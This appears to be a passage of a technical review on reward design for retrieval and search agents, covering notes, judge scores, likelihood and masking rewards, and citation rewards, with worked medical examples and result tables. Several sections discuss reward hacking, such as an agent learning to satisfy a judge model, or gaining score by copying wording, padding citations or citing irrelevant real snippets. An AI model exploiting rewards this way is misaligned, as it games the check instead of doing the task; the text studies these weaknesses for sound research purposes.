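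*EviNote-RAG* (2025) also has the agent write notes, but it checks them with an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. In simplified form, the score is

$$r_n = P(\text{the notes entail the answer})$$

Notes that report the review's finding might score 0.95 for the statement "corticosteroids improve recovery from Bell's palsy", and notes that only describe the symptoms might score 0.05. This check takes one pass through a small classifier and doesn't need a second model to write an answer. But it too compares the notes with an answer, so notes can score well even when their facts came from the agent's memory instead of the sources.

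Entailment models are also unreliable on very short answers. Zhou and colleagues used one to check whether Search-R1's answers on Natural Questions followed from its last stretch of reasoning. The entailment model accepted 58.3% of the answers, although 80.8% appeared word for word in that reasoning. Reading examples by hand, they found that it often rejected answers that did follow. Turning the answer into a full sentence before the check would probably help.

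### Judging whether thoughts take in the retrieved text

The judge model that Zhou and colleagues used on Search-R1 does compare the agent's reasoning with the documents. Given the retrieved text $D_t$ and the thought that follows it, $z_{t+1}$, it returns a 1 if the thought is grounded in the text, consistent with it and responsive to it, and a 0 otherwise. Over *N* searches, the score is

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}J(D_t,z_{t+1})$$

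If the agent identifies Bell's palsy from its first set of passages and then ignores the review in the second set, it scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5.

Judging every rollout with a large commercial model would be too slow and expensive, so Zhou and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on 24,000 labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judge agreed with Claude on 90% of held-out examples and with one of the researchers on 91 of 100. When training the search agent, they gave the judge's score a weight of 0.05, compared with 1.0 for a correct answer, because larger weights lowered accuracy.

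The researchers compared using the judge's score from the start with phasing it in. In the phased version, the agent trained on the answer reward alone for one epoch (a full pass through the training questions), and the weight of the judge's score then rose over the next half epoch. The table gives averages over seven tests.

| Training | Exact match | Thoughts judged to use the retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
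| Search-R1, answer reward only | 0.431 | 0.608 |
| Search-R1 with an added format reward | 0.436 | 0.363 |
| Judge's score added from the start | 0.433 | 0.766 |
| Judge's score phased in | 0.447 | 0.697 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the third row as reward hacking. They think the agent learned to satisfy the judge before it had explored enough ways of searching. The table supports only a mild version of this. Adding the score from the start did not make the agent less accurate than Search-R1, but it eliminated nearly all of the gain from phasing.

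The accuracy gain from phasing is small but looks real. Three runs with different random seeds scored between 0.442 and 0.446, but they were compared with only one Search-R1 model. The same 14-billion-parameter judge supplied the reward and scored the trained agents, so some of the rise in judged use may reflect the agent learning what this judge accepts. Judged use rose from 0.762 to 0.933 on Natural Questions but only from 0.349 to 0.354 on 2Wiki.

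The format row shows another limit of reading transcripts. The agent in that row often went straight from a search to its next query without discussing the documents. The judge found that it used its sources far less than plain Search-R1 did, yet it was slightly more accurate. It may well have drawn on documents that it never discussed, and a judge can miss that kind of use.

### The probability of the agent's own response

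A language model assigns a probability to every token, so a program can calculate how likely a piece of text is with and without the documents in the prompt. If the documents raise an answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.8, the natural logarithm of that probability rises by about 2.08. The model in training can supply these probabilities, so the designer does not need a judge.

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, apply this idea to models that answer from a fixed set of documents $D$, without searching. Labels mark the supporting documents, $D^+$, and the rest are noise. After the model writes a response $y$ to question $q$, the program removes each supporting document in turn, recalculates the response's log-probability and keeps the largest drop:

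$$\mathcal{E}(y)=\log P(y\mid q,D)-\min_{d\in D^+}\log P(y\mid q,D\setminus\{d\})$$

$$R(y)=\begin{cases}\mathcal{E}(y)/\sqrt{T} & \text{if }\mathcal{E}(y)>1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*T* is the number of tokens in the response. Suppose a response of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −40 with all the documents, −52 without the systematic review and −43 without a textbook page. The largest drop is 12, so the reward is 12 / 10 = 1.2.

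Dividing by the square root of *T* corrects for response length. Each extra token can add to the drop, and without a correction, the model soon wrote repetitive text until it hit the length limit. Dividing by *T* itself kept the length fixed and slowed learning. With the square root, responses grew longer at first and then levelled off. The threshold of 1 removes noise, since more than 95% of responses in the training data that scored below it contained nothing from the supporting documents.

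Tan and colleagues also had to drop the penalty that keeps the model close to its reference copy, because training collapsed within 20 steps at penalty weights from 0.01 to 0.05. They attribute this to a direct conflict between the reward, which pushes up the probability of a response given its documents, and the penalty, which resists any such change.

The result was tested on PRGB, a benchmark that replaces facts with placeholders so a model cannot answer from memory. The table compares models trained on accuracy alone with models trained on the likelihood reward alone.

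| Model | Accuracy reward | Likelihood reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, answering directly | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning first | 85.9 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering directly | 76.7 | 78.7 |

The benefit therefore ranges from nothing to 3.6 points. On a wider set of questions, Tan and colleagues' final model answered 83.8% correctly with documents and 27.9% without. Accuracy without documents hardly changed during training, so the model got better at using documents and did not simply memorise more facts.

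This reward doesn't depend on whether the response is correct, so a response that faithfully repeats a document's mistake can score as high as a correct one. Tan and colleagues' preferred version therefore multiplies the score by correctness. Copying a document's wording can also raise the score, because the model is much less likely to produce the same words without the document. The need for labels is a bigger obstacle for search agents, since web searches don't label which results are supporting evidence.

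### The probability of the reference answer

Scoring the reference answer instead prevents a wrong response from earning credit for itself. The text that the scoring model reads still matters. Some earlier methods compute the reference answer's probability from the whole transcript, including the agent's thoughts. On the facial palsy question, an agent could then raise that probability by writing "this probably needs corticosteroids" in a thought, even if its search found nothing.

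Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, prevent this by leaving out the thoughts and queries. A frozen copy of the current model reads only the question $x$ and the documents $D$ retrieved so far. The score is the average log-probability of the reference answer's *L* tokens:

$$\Phi(D)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\log\pi(y^*_\ell\mid x,D,y^*_{<\ell})$$

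A score closer to zero means that the answer is more likely. Rewording a thought cannot change it, because only new documents can. Each search then earns credit for the progress from just before that search to the end of the rollout. With a limit of three searches and a scaling constant of 2, the credit for search *k* is

$$U_k=\frac{\Phi(D_3)-\Phi(D_{k-1})}{6}$$

Wang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a rollout whose score starts at −8.

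| Search | Score afterwards | Change | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, finds useful passages | −4 | +4 | +1/6 |
| 2, finds distracting passages | −7 | −3 | −1/2 |
| 3, finds nothing new | −7 | 0 | 0 |

The change of +4 means the first search made each answer token about 55 times as likely, on a geometric average. The second search undid most of that. Another tested version caps each change at 2 in either direction. In this example, the capped changes for the first two searches are +2 and −2, so the useful first search would get no reward.

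The program compares these credits with those of other rollouts for the same question. It then adds a small adjustment to the advantage of each search, which applies to the query and the thought before it. A search that returns no new documents cannot receive a positive adjustment.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a linking document may not immediately make the answer more likely. Counting progress to the end of the rollout lets such a document earn credit for later progress. Suppose the score starts at −6, stays there after a search that identifies Bell's palsy, and rises to −1 after a search that finds the review. Both searches earn 5/6. But a first search that returned new but irrelevant pages would also earn 5/6 if the second search still found the review. Comparing many rollouts can reduce this error, but the scores from a single rollout aren't enough to detect it.

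They trained agents with and without this credit and measured exact match across seven tests. With the credit, the 3-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 37.2 to 38.2, and the 7-billion-parameter agent's from 37.8 to 42.6. The larger gain probably somewhat overstates the benefit, because the 7-billion-parameter GRPO baseline was barely better than the smaller one. Compared with RLOO, another algorithm that uses only the answer reward and reached 40.6 at that size, the gain is about two points.

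The credit also gives the agent something to learn from when every answer in a group is wrong. In the smaller agent's training, it produced a usable signal in 97.8% of such groups. But having a signal doesn't guarantee better accuracy. When Wang and colleagues applied the step-capped credit only to the query tokens, not to the thought before them, 98.0% of these groups had a signal, but exact match fell to 35.3, below plain GRPO.

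Leaving out the agent's reasoning stops hints from inflating the score, but the score then does not measure whether the agent used what it found. An agent that retrieves the review and then answers from memory gets the same search credit as one that reads the review carefully. The score measures how useful the documents would be to a reader, so a designer who wants to reward the agent for using them would need to add another score.

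### Hiding the evidence from the next step

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, score the agent's own next step. After a search returns results $E_t$, the agent writes a thought and usually another query. The program calculates how likely those exact words are with the results visible, and again with the results masked:

$$s_t=\frac{1}{m}\Big[\log\pi(a_{t+1}\mid h_t,E_t)-\log\pi(a_{t+1}\mid h_t,M(E_t))\Big]$$

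Here $a_{t+1}$ is the next thought and query, *m* is its length in tokens, $h_t$ is everything before the results, and $M(E_t)$ is the masked results. A model draws on earlier text through attention, and masking blocks attention from the new tokens to the results. The results stay in place, so the length and position of everything else are unchanged. The program rescores words the agent has already written, so it doesn't need a new rollout.

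Suppose an agent reads its first results, recognises Bell's palsy and writes 40 tokens that end with a query about drug trials. Their log-probability is −20 with the results visible and −52 with them masked, so the score is 32 / 40 = 0.8. Another agent, which had guessed Bell's palsy before it searched, writes nearly the same 40 tokens. Masking the results lowers their log-probability only from −18 to −20, so the score is 0.05. A judge who compared only the results and the thought might rate both agents equally.

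The extra scoring lengthened each training step by 9% for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 5% for a 7-billion-parameter one. When Guo and colleagues scored the whole remaining rollout instead of just its next step, the smaller model's average F1 fell from 0.456 to 0.342. They attribute the drop to interference from later decisions and search results.

A high score shows that the results changed the next step, but the change may be for the worse. Guo and colleagues therefore report two further rates. The supportive utilisation rate is the share of rollouts whose reasoning depends on evidence that supports the reference answer. The irrelevant utilisation rate is the share whose reasoning relies on evidence that does not help or that points the wrong way. Both rates come from judgments of the transcripts and not from removing evidence, so they measure apparent use even though the reward itself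 comes from masking. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Reward | Supportive utilisation | Irrelevant utilisation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 0.372 |
| Masking score only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 0.430 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 0.504 |

Training the agent on the masking score alone made it use both helpful and unhelpful text more than twice as often. Adding the answer reward brought its use of unhelpful text back down, because agents that follow misleading passages get more answers wrong.

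The F1 column makes the masking score alone look more effective than it is, because the 0.372 in the first row repeats the score of a Search-R1 baseline. Guo and colleagues' own GRPO run, which used only the answer reward, reached 0.429, practically the same as with the masking score alone. The combination still beats that run by 7.5 points.

They then varied which text the program masked when calculating the score. They tested all four versions on the 3-billion-parameter model and kept the answer reward in each.

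| Text masked | Supportive utilisation | Irrelevant utilisation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random stretch of the context | 35.0% | 34.5% | 0.382 |
| Only supportive evidence | 62.5% | 14.2% | 0.448 |
| Only unhelpful evidence | 28.4% | 45.3% | 0.345 |
| All the latest results | 55.2% | 10.6% | 0.456 |

Masking only the unhelpful passages rewards the agent for depending on them. That version had the highest irrelevant utilisation and the lowest accuracy, and the answer reward did not correct this. Guo and colleagues conclude that rewarding sensitivity to arbitrary retrieved text can reinforce dependence on unhelpful evidence. Masking all the latest results worked about as well as masking labelled supportive evidence, so the method can work without labels. But these agents searched a fixed local collection. On the open web, where a search may return mostly poor pages, masking all the results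 could produce outcomes closer to those in the third row.

The score also covers only the agent's thoughts and queries, not its final answer. An agent can retell a blog post at length in its thoughts, which makes their wording highly dependent on the post, and then give the same answer it would have given without reading it.

### Why removing one document at a time misleads

Masking a whole set of results gives one score for the search. Removing documents one at a time and measuring the loss from each removal gives a score for each document, but these scores are wrong when the value of one document depends on another.

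In the facial palsy example, suppose document A explains that a drooping forehead points to Bell's palsy, and document B reports that corticosteroids improve recovery from Bell's palsy. Neither helps without the other. If *V* is the value of a set of documents, then *V*(A) = *V*(B) = 0 and *V*(A, B) = 0.8. The credit for each document depends on the method:

| Method | Credit for A | Credit for B | Total |
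|---|---|---|---|
| Add A, then B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Remove one at a time from the pair | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Average over both orders of adding | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Adding the documents in order gives A no credit, although B is useless without it. Removing them one at a time gives each document credit for the full value of the pair, so the total credit is twice the pair's value. The average in the last row is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result. Calculating it requires the value of every subset, which means 64 calculations for six documents.

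Duplicates produce the opposite error. If A and B both state the answer, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero. This is a problem for search agents because web pages often repeat one another. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with eight paraphrased copies of a claim, removing one copy would leave seven others that make the same claim.

Tan and colleagues' reward uses only the largest drop for the whole response, so it doesn't count the joint value twice. The reward is still small or zero when two supporting documents contain the same information.

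Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, whose subtitle is *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning*, offer a partial remedy. They train models to read long texts rather than to search. The model builds a small evidence memory, where it can add a passage, drop one, or link two passages by explaining how they support the answer together. A frozen 4-billion-parameter verifier calculates $\ell(E)$, the average negative log-probability of the reference answer's tokens given evidence *E*. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the value of the evidence is

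$$V(E)=\frac{\ell(\varnothing)-\ell(E)}{\ell(\varnothing)}$$

If the evidence lowers $\ell$ from 5 to 1, its value is 0.8. The reward for adding passage *e* combines its immediate gain with hindsight credit, which is the loss from removing it from the final memory $E_F$. Apart from a cap on the immediate gain, the formula is

$$r_{\text{add}}(e)=0.6\,\big[V(E_k)-V(E_{k-1})\big]+0.4\,\big[V(E_F)-V(E_F\setminus\{e\})\big]_+$$

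The plus sign means a negative loss counts as zero. With A added first, A earns 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and B earns 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.80. The later passage still earns more, but the model is now also rewarded for adding the first one.

To find out whether two passages work together, Gao and Marttinen also remove both at once:

$$\text{Syn}(i,j)=V(E_F)-V(E_F\setminus\{i\})-V(E_F\setminus\{j\})+V(E_F\setminus\{i,j\})$$

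For A and B, this synergy score is 0.8 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.8. For two independent passages worth 0.4 each, it is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0 = 0. For two duplicates, it is 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.8. The model receives the synergy score when it links the two passages, unless the score is negative. However, with three copies of the same passage, the score for any two is 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.8 = 0, the same as for two independent passages, so it makes sense to remove near-duplicates before scoring.

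Qwen2.5-14B scored 38.8 on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents, after training on the answer reward alone. It scored 40.1 with an added reward for selecting labelled evidence and 43.5 with the full set of evidence rewards. Without the link reward, the model's final memory contained less of the evidence it needed. Gao and Marttinen filtered out training questions for which a single passage supplied more than 80% of the evidence's value. The benefit could therefore be smaller on ordinary search questions, many of which need only one good page.

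### Cost, reference answers and reliance

The measures differ in what a designer has to supply and in what a high score can establish.

| Measure | Extra work in training | Needs a reference answer? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R-Search* | A small model writes one answer per rollout | Yes | Apparent use: whether the notes are enough to answer from |
| EviNote-RAG | One entailment check on the notes | Not for a check against the agent's own answer | Apparent use: whether the notes support the answer |
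| Zhou and colleagues | One judgment per search by a 14-billion-parameter model | No | Apparent use: whether the thought reflects the results |
| Tan and colleagues | One scoring pass with all documents and one for each supporting document | No, but it needs labelled supporting documents | Reliance of the response's wording on one document |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to four short scoring passes per rollout | Yes | Usefulness of the documents, whether or not the agent used them |
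| Guo and colleagues | One masked scoring pass, adding 5–9% to training time | No | Reliance of the next step's wording on the latest results |
| Gao and Marttinen | Short verifier passes for each change to the memory, each kept passage and each linked pair | Yes | Usefulness of the passages to a separate verifier |

The third column covers only the source score. All of these systems also check correctness against reference answers, except the likelihood-only version of Tan and colleagues' reward.

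How well removing evidence measures an agent's reliance on it depends on which model loses the evidence. Gao and Marttinen remove passages from a verifier's input, so their score measures how much the passages help that verifier, but the agent might have known the answer without them. Guo and colleagues mask the search results from the agent itself, which comes closer to measuring reliance.

Even their score does not show whether the final answer would change without the source. The only direct test is to rerun the model without it, and a reliable test needs several repeats because random sampling can change the answer even when the source had no effect. For training, masking is probably the best compromise when the designer can access the model's probabilities and attention. The designer could then rerun a small sample of rollouts without their sources to check that a rising score means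 the answers depend on those sources.

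## Rewarding citations

Readers of an answer can check its citations but not its masking score, which requires access to the agent's own probabilities. They can compare each statement with the passage cited for it and decide whether the passage supports it. A judge model can do the same during training, without a reference answer.

This check tests only whether the cited passage supports the statement. It does not show that the agent relied on the source, because the agent may have added the citation after deciding what to write. A supported statement can also be false if the passage is wrong. Because the judge checks only what the agent wrote, the agent is not penalized for leaving out a study that contradicts its answer.

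Two early systems relied on human judgments. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to browse the web and quote passages as references, and trained a reward model on human comparisons between answers. *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, which backs its answers with verbatim quotations. Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The paper warns that not all claims supported by evidence are true.

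### Citation recall and precision in DR Tulu

Citation recall is the share of statements needing support that get it from their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant to the statement they are attached to. If an answer makes four factual statements and its citations support three of them, recall is 75%. If it has five citations and one is irrelevant to its statement, precision is 80%.

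Both measures went into the training reward that Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, used for an 8-billion-parameter agent that writes long research reports. The agent puts each cited claim between a pair of markers, which carry the identifiers of one or more snippets (short passages that its searches returned). The reward takes five steps:

1. A program splits the answer into claims and records the identifiers that each claim cites.
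2. It calculates what share of the distinct identifiers match a snippet the agent really retrieved. This is the format score, $R_{\text{fmt}}$, and it is 0 if the answer cites nothing.
3. For each cited claim, a judge model reads the cited snippets joined together and rates their support as full (1), partial (0.5) or none (0). This is the claim's recall, $r$. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one, and $r$ is 0 if it does and 1 if it does not.
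4. The judge also decides whether the joined snippets are relevant to the claim. This is the claim's precision, $p$, which is 1 or 0. A claim with no citation gets 1.
5. The program combines the two ratings for each claim, averages over all claims and adds the format score.

For a claim $c$, the combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, or 0 if both are 0:

$$f(c)=\frac{2\,r(c)\,p(c)}{r(c)+p(c)}$$

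The citation reward for an answer with a set of claims $C$ is

$$R_{\text{cite}}=0.6\cdot\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}f(c)+0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

Suppose the agent expands its facial palsy answer to three claims, and the systematic review is snippet 12.

| Claim | Citation | Recall | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corticosteroids improve recovery from Bell's palsy | Snippet 12, which reports this | 1 | 1 | 1 |
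| Antivirals alone do not improve recovery, and they often cause nausea | Snippet 12, which does not mention nausea | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Treatment should start within three days | None, although the claim needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average score is 0.556. The only identifier is valid, so the format score is 1 and the reward is 0.6 × 0.556 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.73. A supporting citation for the third claim would raise the reward to 0.93. If the agent instead added an invented identifier to the first claim and the judge's ratings stayed the same, only half of the distinct identifiers would be valid and the reward would fall to 0.53.

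Precision has very little effect on the score. If the joined snippets support a claim even partly, they are relevant to it, so precision is 1. If they give no support, recall is 0 and the claim scores 0 whatever its precision. In practice a claim can score only 1, 0.67 or 0. And since the judge reads the snippets together, adding an irrelevant snippet to a good one doesn't lower the score. Rating each snippet separately would fix this, but it would take more judgments.

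The format score also sets a floor. An answer that cites real snippets with no bearing on its claims still earns 0.4.

The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, already has a large workload. The trained agent averaged about 36 citations per answer on one science benchmark, and each training step used 256 rollouts. If each citation corresponded to one claim, two ratings per claim would mean about 18,000 ratings per step.

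### DeepRubric's stricter format score

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, kept the weights of 0.6 for support and 0.4 for format, but changed what counts as good format:

$$R_{\text{fmt}}=v\,m\,(0.7+0.1\,d+0.2\,n)$$

Here $v$ is the share of valid identifiers, and $m$ is the share of cited claims that are long enough to be meaningful (at least 18 characters and four words or similar units). The spread score $d$ is higher when citations are spread throughout the answer, and $n$ is the number of distinct valid citations divided by six, capped at 1.

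The three-claim answer cites one snippet, so $n$ is 1/6. Its format score is between 0.73 and 0.83, depending on the spread, and its citation reward is between 0.63 and 0.67. Citing five more snippets would raise the citation reward by 0.067, even though one good review may be enough to answer the question. The citation reward makes up a fifth of the total reward, so the total would rise by only about 0.013, but that can still rank one rollout above another that would otherwise tie with it.

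Zhu and colleagues also published their judge's instructions, which set a loose standard for support. The judge should rate a statement as fully supported if the snippet backs most of its information, so a medical statement could get that rating even if the snippet doesn't back the dose. One of the evaluation judges in DR Tulu has an even looser rule for sources with only a title available. It counts such a source as supporting if the title suggests the paper is likely to be relevant.

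### What happened to citation quality

Both teams tested their agents on ScholarQA-CS2, a set of 100 questions about scientific literature. The figures for DR Tulu after 1,000 and 1,900 steps come from Zhu and colleagues.

| Agent | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search, before training | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| DR Tulu, after imitating example reports | 65.3 | 51.6 |
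| DR Tulu, 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| DR Tulu, 1,900 steps | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| DR Tulu, 4,000 steps | 90.5 | 71.6 |
| DeepRubric, after imitating example reports | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| DeepRubric, 75 steps of reinforcement learning | 89.3 | 72.1 |
| DeepRubric, 140 steps | 91.5 | 72.2 |

Neither team used the benchmark's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in training, so the agents did more than learn the preferences of one judge. It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from the citation reward.

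Shao and colleagues switched the reward off after step 650 because it had stopped improving and calls to the judge were slowing training. They switched it back on from step 3,350 to the end because citation performance was dropping. In the table, precision and recall both fell by about two points between steps 1,000 and 1,900, which fits that account. Precision had recovered by the end, but recall had not. With only 100 questions, though, differences this small could be noise.

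They also trained two copies of the step 650 checkpoint until step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without it. The copy with the reward averaged 60.6 on four benchmarks, and the copy without it averaged 61.2. On ScholarQA-CS2, the scores were 86.4 and 86.7, respectively. The overall score on that benchmark is the average of four parts, including citation precision and citation recall, so a large drop in citation quality would probably have been visible.

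So another 650 steps with the reward made no clear difference. But both copies had already trained with it for the first 650 steps, when citation quality may have improved the most. Shao and colleagues did not train an agent without it from the start. Other parts of the training also encouraged citations, including a separate format reward of 0.3 for including at least one.

In DeepRubric, most of the improvement in precision and recall came before training with rewards. Imitating reports that GPT-5.1 had written for 200 questions raised precision by 30 points and recall by 21. Reinforcement learning then raised precision by less than eight points and recall by 11. In their ablations, Zhu and colleagues change how they build the rubrics (lists of criteria for scoring a report) but keep the citation reward in every version, so the ablations do not isolate its effect either.

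The least demanding plan that fits these results is to teach the citation format with a few hundred good examples, use the reward early in training, then turn it off and measure citation quality at regular intervals to decide when to turn it back on. Some other schemes give citation-aware rubric rewards only for correct answers, which is harder to do for long reports with no single correct answer.

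### Rewarding the choice of reference

If a dataset labels which passages contain the evidence, a program can reward the agent for naming those passages, without a judge. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Effective and Transparent RAG* with ARENA, a model that answers questions using 10 to 20 supplied passages and does not search. It lists the numbers of the passages it finds useful, explains its reasoning and gives a short answer.

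The reference reward is 1 if the list matches the labels exactly, 0.5 if it only partly overlaps with them and 0 if there is no overlap. The model also gets one point for the right format and one for the right answer. If all three scores are 1, it gets a bonus of 10.

| Answer | References | Total reward, with the right format |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Exact match | 13 |
| Right | Partial match | 2.5 |
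| Right | No match | 2 |
| Wrong | Exact match | 2 |
| Wrong | Partial match | 1.5 |

The bonus dominates training whenever one rollout in a group earns it. For example, if four rollouts earn rewards of 13, 2.5, 2.5 and 2, their advantages are +1.73, −0.54, −0.54 and −0.65. Only the fourth answer is wrong, but the update discourages the second and third almost as strongly because they missed the bonus by listing one passage too many or too few. This teaches the model to be exact about references, but it depends heavily on the labels. If a second passage states the same fact but isn't labeled, the model loses the bonus when it lists that passage.

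ARENA answered more questions correctly than a model trained by ordinary GRPO with only format and accuracy rewards. Exact match rose from 53.4% to 62.8% on HotpotQA, from 62.0% to 66.0% on 2Wiki and from 33.2% to 40.0% on MuSiQue. Each test had 500 questions, so the gain on 2Wiki could be mostly noise. ARENA also chose relevant passages more accurately. But the ordinary GRPO model also used a different output format and had neither the bonus nor ARENA's more stable penalty for drifting from the reference model. The ablation by Ren and colleagues removes only the stable penalty, so the contribution of the reference reward is unknown.

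Scientific papers already contain similar labels, because their authors chose what to cite. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed the citation from a passage and trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to find the missing paper through a scholarly search engine. The reward is 1 for the paper the author cited and 0 for any other. Training on 350 passages raised accuracy on 299 newer passages from 49.4% to 59.8%. The 95% interval for the gain is 6.4 to 14.5 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

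The agent can only select papers that its searches returned, so it cannot invent references. However, the reward does not check whether a selected paper supports the passage. The agent gets no credit for a different paper that supports the passage as well as the original citation does, and it gets full credit for matching a citation that the original author chose carelessly.

### MedCaseAgent's reward for finding the source article

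The clearest ablation of a source reward in this group tests a reward for finding an article rather than citing it. In *MedCaseAgent*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns clinical notes and images into case reports on rare diseases. They made the training notes by stripping published case reports down to facts about the patient, so every set of notes has a known source article. The planning model earns part of its reward when its search queries retrieve that article. A program checks this by matching the article's DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). They hide the article when the system writes its report, so the system cannot copy it.

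This reward is meant to teach the system to pick out the unusual features of a case, since a query must do that to find the one article about this patient. A real new patient has no published article to find, but the same skill should help the system find similar patients.

The DOI reward is one of six parts of the total reward and has a weight of 0.20. When Chu and colleagues removed it and scaled up the other weights, the average of four evaluation measures fell from 71.68 to 69.83. Report quality fell from 67.23 to 65.37, and the share of cases the system recognised as rare or new fell from 59.08% to 55.78%.

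The drop is modest. Chu and colleagues also tried four sets of weights that all included the DOI reward, and their averages differed by up to 1.03 points. The chosen weights did best, so the worst set averaged about 70.65, less than a point above the version with no DOI reward. The result suggests that the DOI reward helps the system search, but it offers little evidence about whether the system's citations support its claims. A separate part of the reward, which checks for valid DOIs and for overlap with other retrieved evidence, stayed in place throughout.

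### Using the model's confidence to value citations

A citation can be accurate and still lead a model to the wrong answer. *Not All Citations Are Equal* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on a large set of medical multiple-choice questions. The model answered 75.2% correctly from memory and 73.4% when it relied on web results. On the harder benchmarks, web results lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 64.2%. In a smaller experiment, accuracy was highest when the model received only the citations that had appeared most often in correct answers, and it fell sharply without them.

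Gao and colleagues looked for a cheap way to recognise these useful citations and chose entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. For a position $o$ in the text, with probability $p(v)$ for each possible token $v$, it is

$$H(o)=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

They averaged entropy over the tokens in each citation. The half of citations that appeared most often in correct answers had lower entropy than the other half in all four models tested. But the difference was tiny in three of them, such as DeepSeek-V3, where the averages were 0.490 and 0.493. Only Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model they went on to train, showed a clear gap, at 0.383 against 0.426.

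The reward uses a group's correct answers to value the citations in its wrong ones. Correct answers get the usual accuracy and format rewards. The program then standardises the entropy of each citation that appears in them and gives it the value

$$v(c)=-\tanh\big(H_{\text{std}}(c)\big)$$

A wrong answer receives the sum of its citations' values, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$. If it cites something that no correct answer cited, that citation gets the average of the negative values.

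Suppose the correct answers to a question use three citations with entropies of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The standardised entropies are about −1.22, 0 and +1.22, so the citations' scores are +0.84, 0 and −0.84. A wrong answer that cites only the first gets a reward of 0.84$\alpha$. If it also includes a citation found in no correct answer, its reward is 0.84$\alpha$ − 0.84$\alpha$ = 0. Gao and colleagues kept the penalty for such citations moderate because a harsher one might teach the model to cite everything.

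The comparison with ordinary GRPO isolates the entropy reward reasonably well, because both models started from the same supervised training.

| Benchmark | Before training, with citations | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA | 26.73 | 33.59 | 34.04 |
| CM-Exam | 87.40 | 84.80 | 87.40 |
| GPQA | 59.34 | 58.97 | 58.97 |
| SuperGPQA | 54.71 | 57.28 | 59.00 |
| Average | 57.05 | 58.66 | 59.85 |

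The entropy reward added 1.2 points on average. Most of that gain came from CM-Exam, where the reward only brought accuracy back to its level before training.

This reward is easy to apply because it needs no judge and no labels for evidence, but it does not compare a citation with the statement it accompanies. Low entropy means the model is confident when it writes about a source, and a model can be confident about a false claim it has read many times. Gao and colleagues measured accuracy but not whether the citations supported the statements, so their results do not show whether the citations improved.

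### Shared origins and conflicting sources

Checking one claim at a time also misses relationships between sources. Suppose a drug company issues a press release about a new treatment for Bell's palsy, and three news sites rewrite it. An agent that cites all three sites appears to have three sources but has only one. Each page supports the claim, so DR Tulu's judge would give full marks. DeepRubric's format score would be slightly higher than for a single citation, because it counts distinct snippets. A citation count would also reward an agent for citing several of the eight paraphrased copies of a claim in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

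Conflicts between sources cause a different problem. Suppose the agent retrieves the systematic review, which finds that antivirals alone do not help, and a small, older trial that reports a benefit. The agent recommends aciclovir and cites only the trial. The trial backs the agent's claim, so support is full and the citation reward can reach 1.0. The judge never receives the review because the agent didn't cite it.

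The benchmark for cross-source evidence grounding described earlier avoids this limitation because it also takes uncited documents into account. It assigns labels with a six-layer decision tree and reports a rise in the mean label from 2.83 to 4.19. Either fewer unsupported claims or better handling of conflicts could raise this mean, so a designer would need to count each kind of error separately to see which became rarer.

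A judge that receives every retrieved document can check for both shared origins and conflicts. If pages share the same study, quotations or near-identical wording, it can count them as one source. If sources conflict, it can check whether the answer mentions the disagreement and gives a good reason for its choice, such as a larger or better-designed study. The number of pages on each side is a poor reason, since several may be copies. Including every document makes the judge's input much longer and more expensive to process. A designer could shorten it by first grouping near-duplicates with a simple text comparison, then sending the judge one page from each group.

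### Full support from a poor source

None of these rewards depends on the quality of the cited source. If the systematic review in the three-claim example were replaced with an unsigned blog post that made the same two statements about corticosteroids and antivirals, the judge's ratings and the reward of 0.73 would not change. DeepRubric's support prompt contains the question, the statement and the snippet's text, but no separate field for the publisher.

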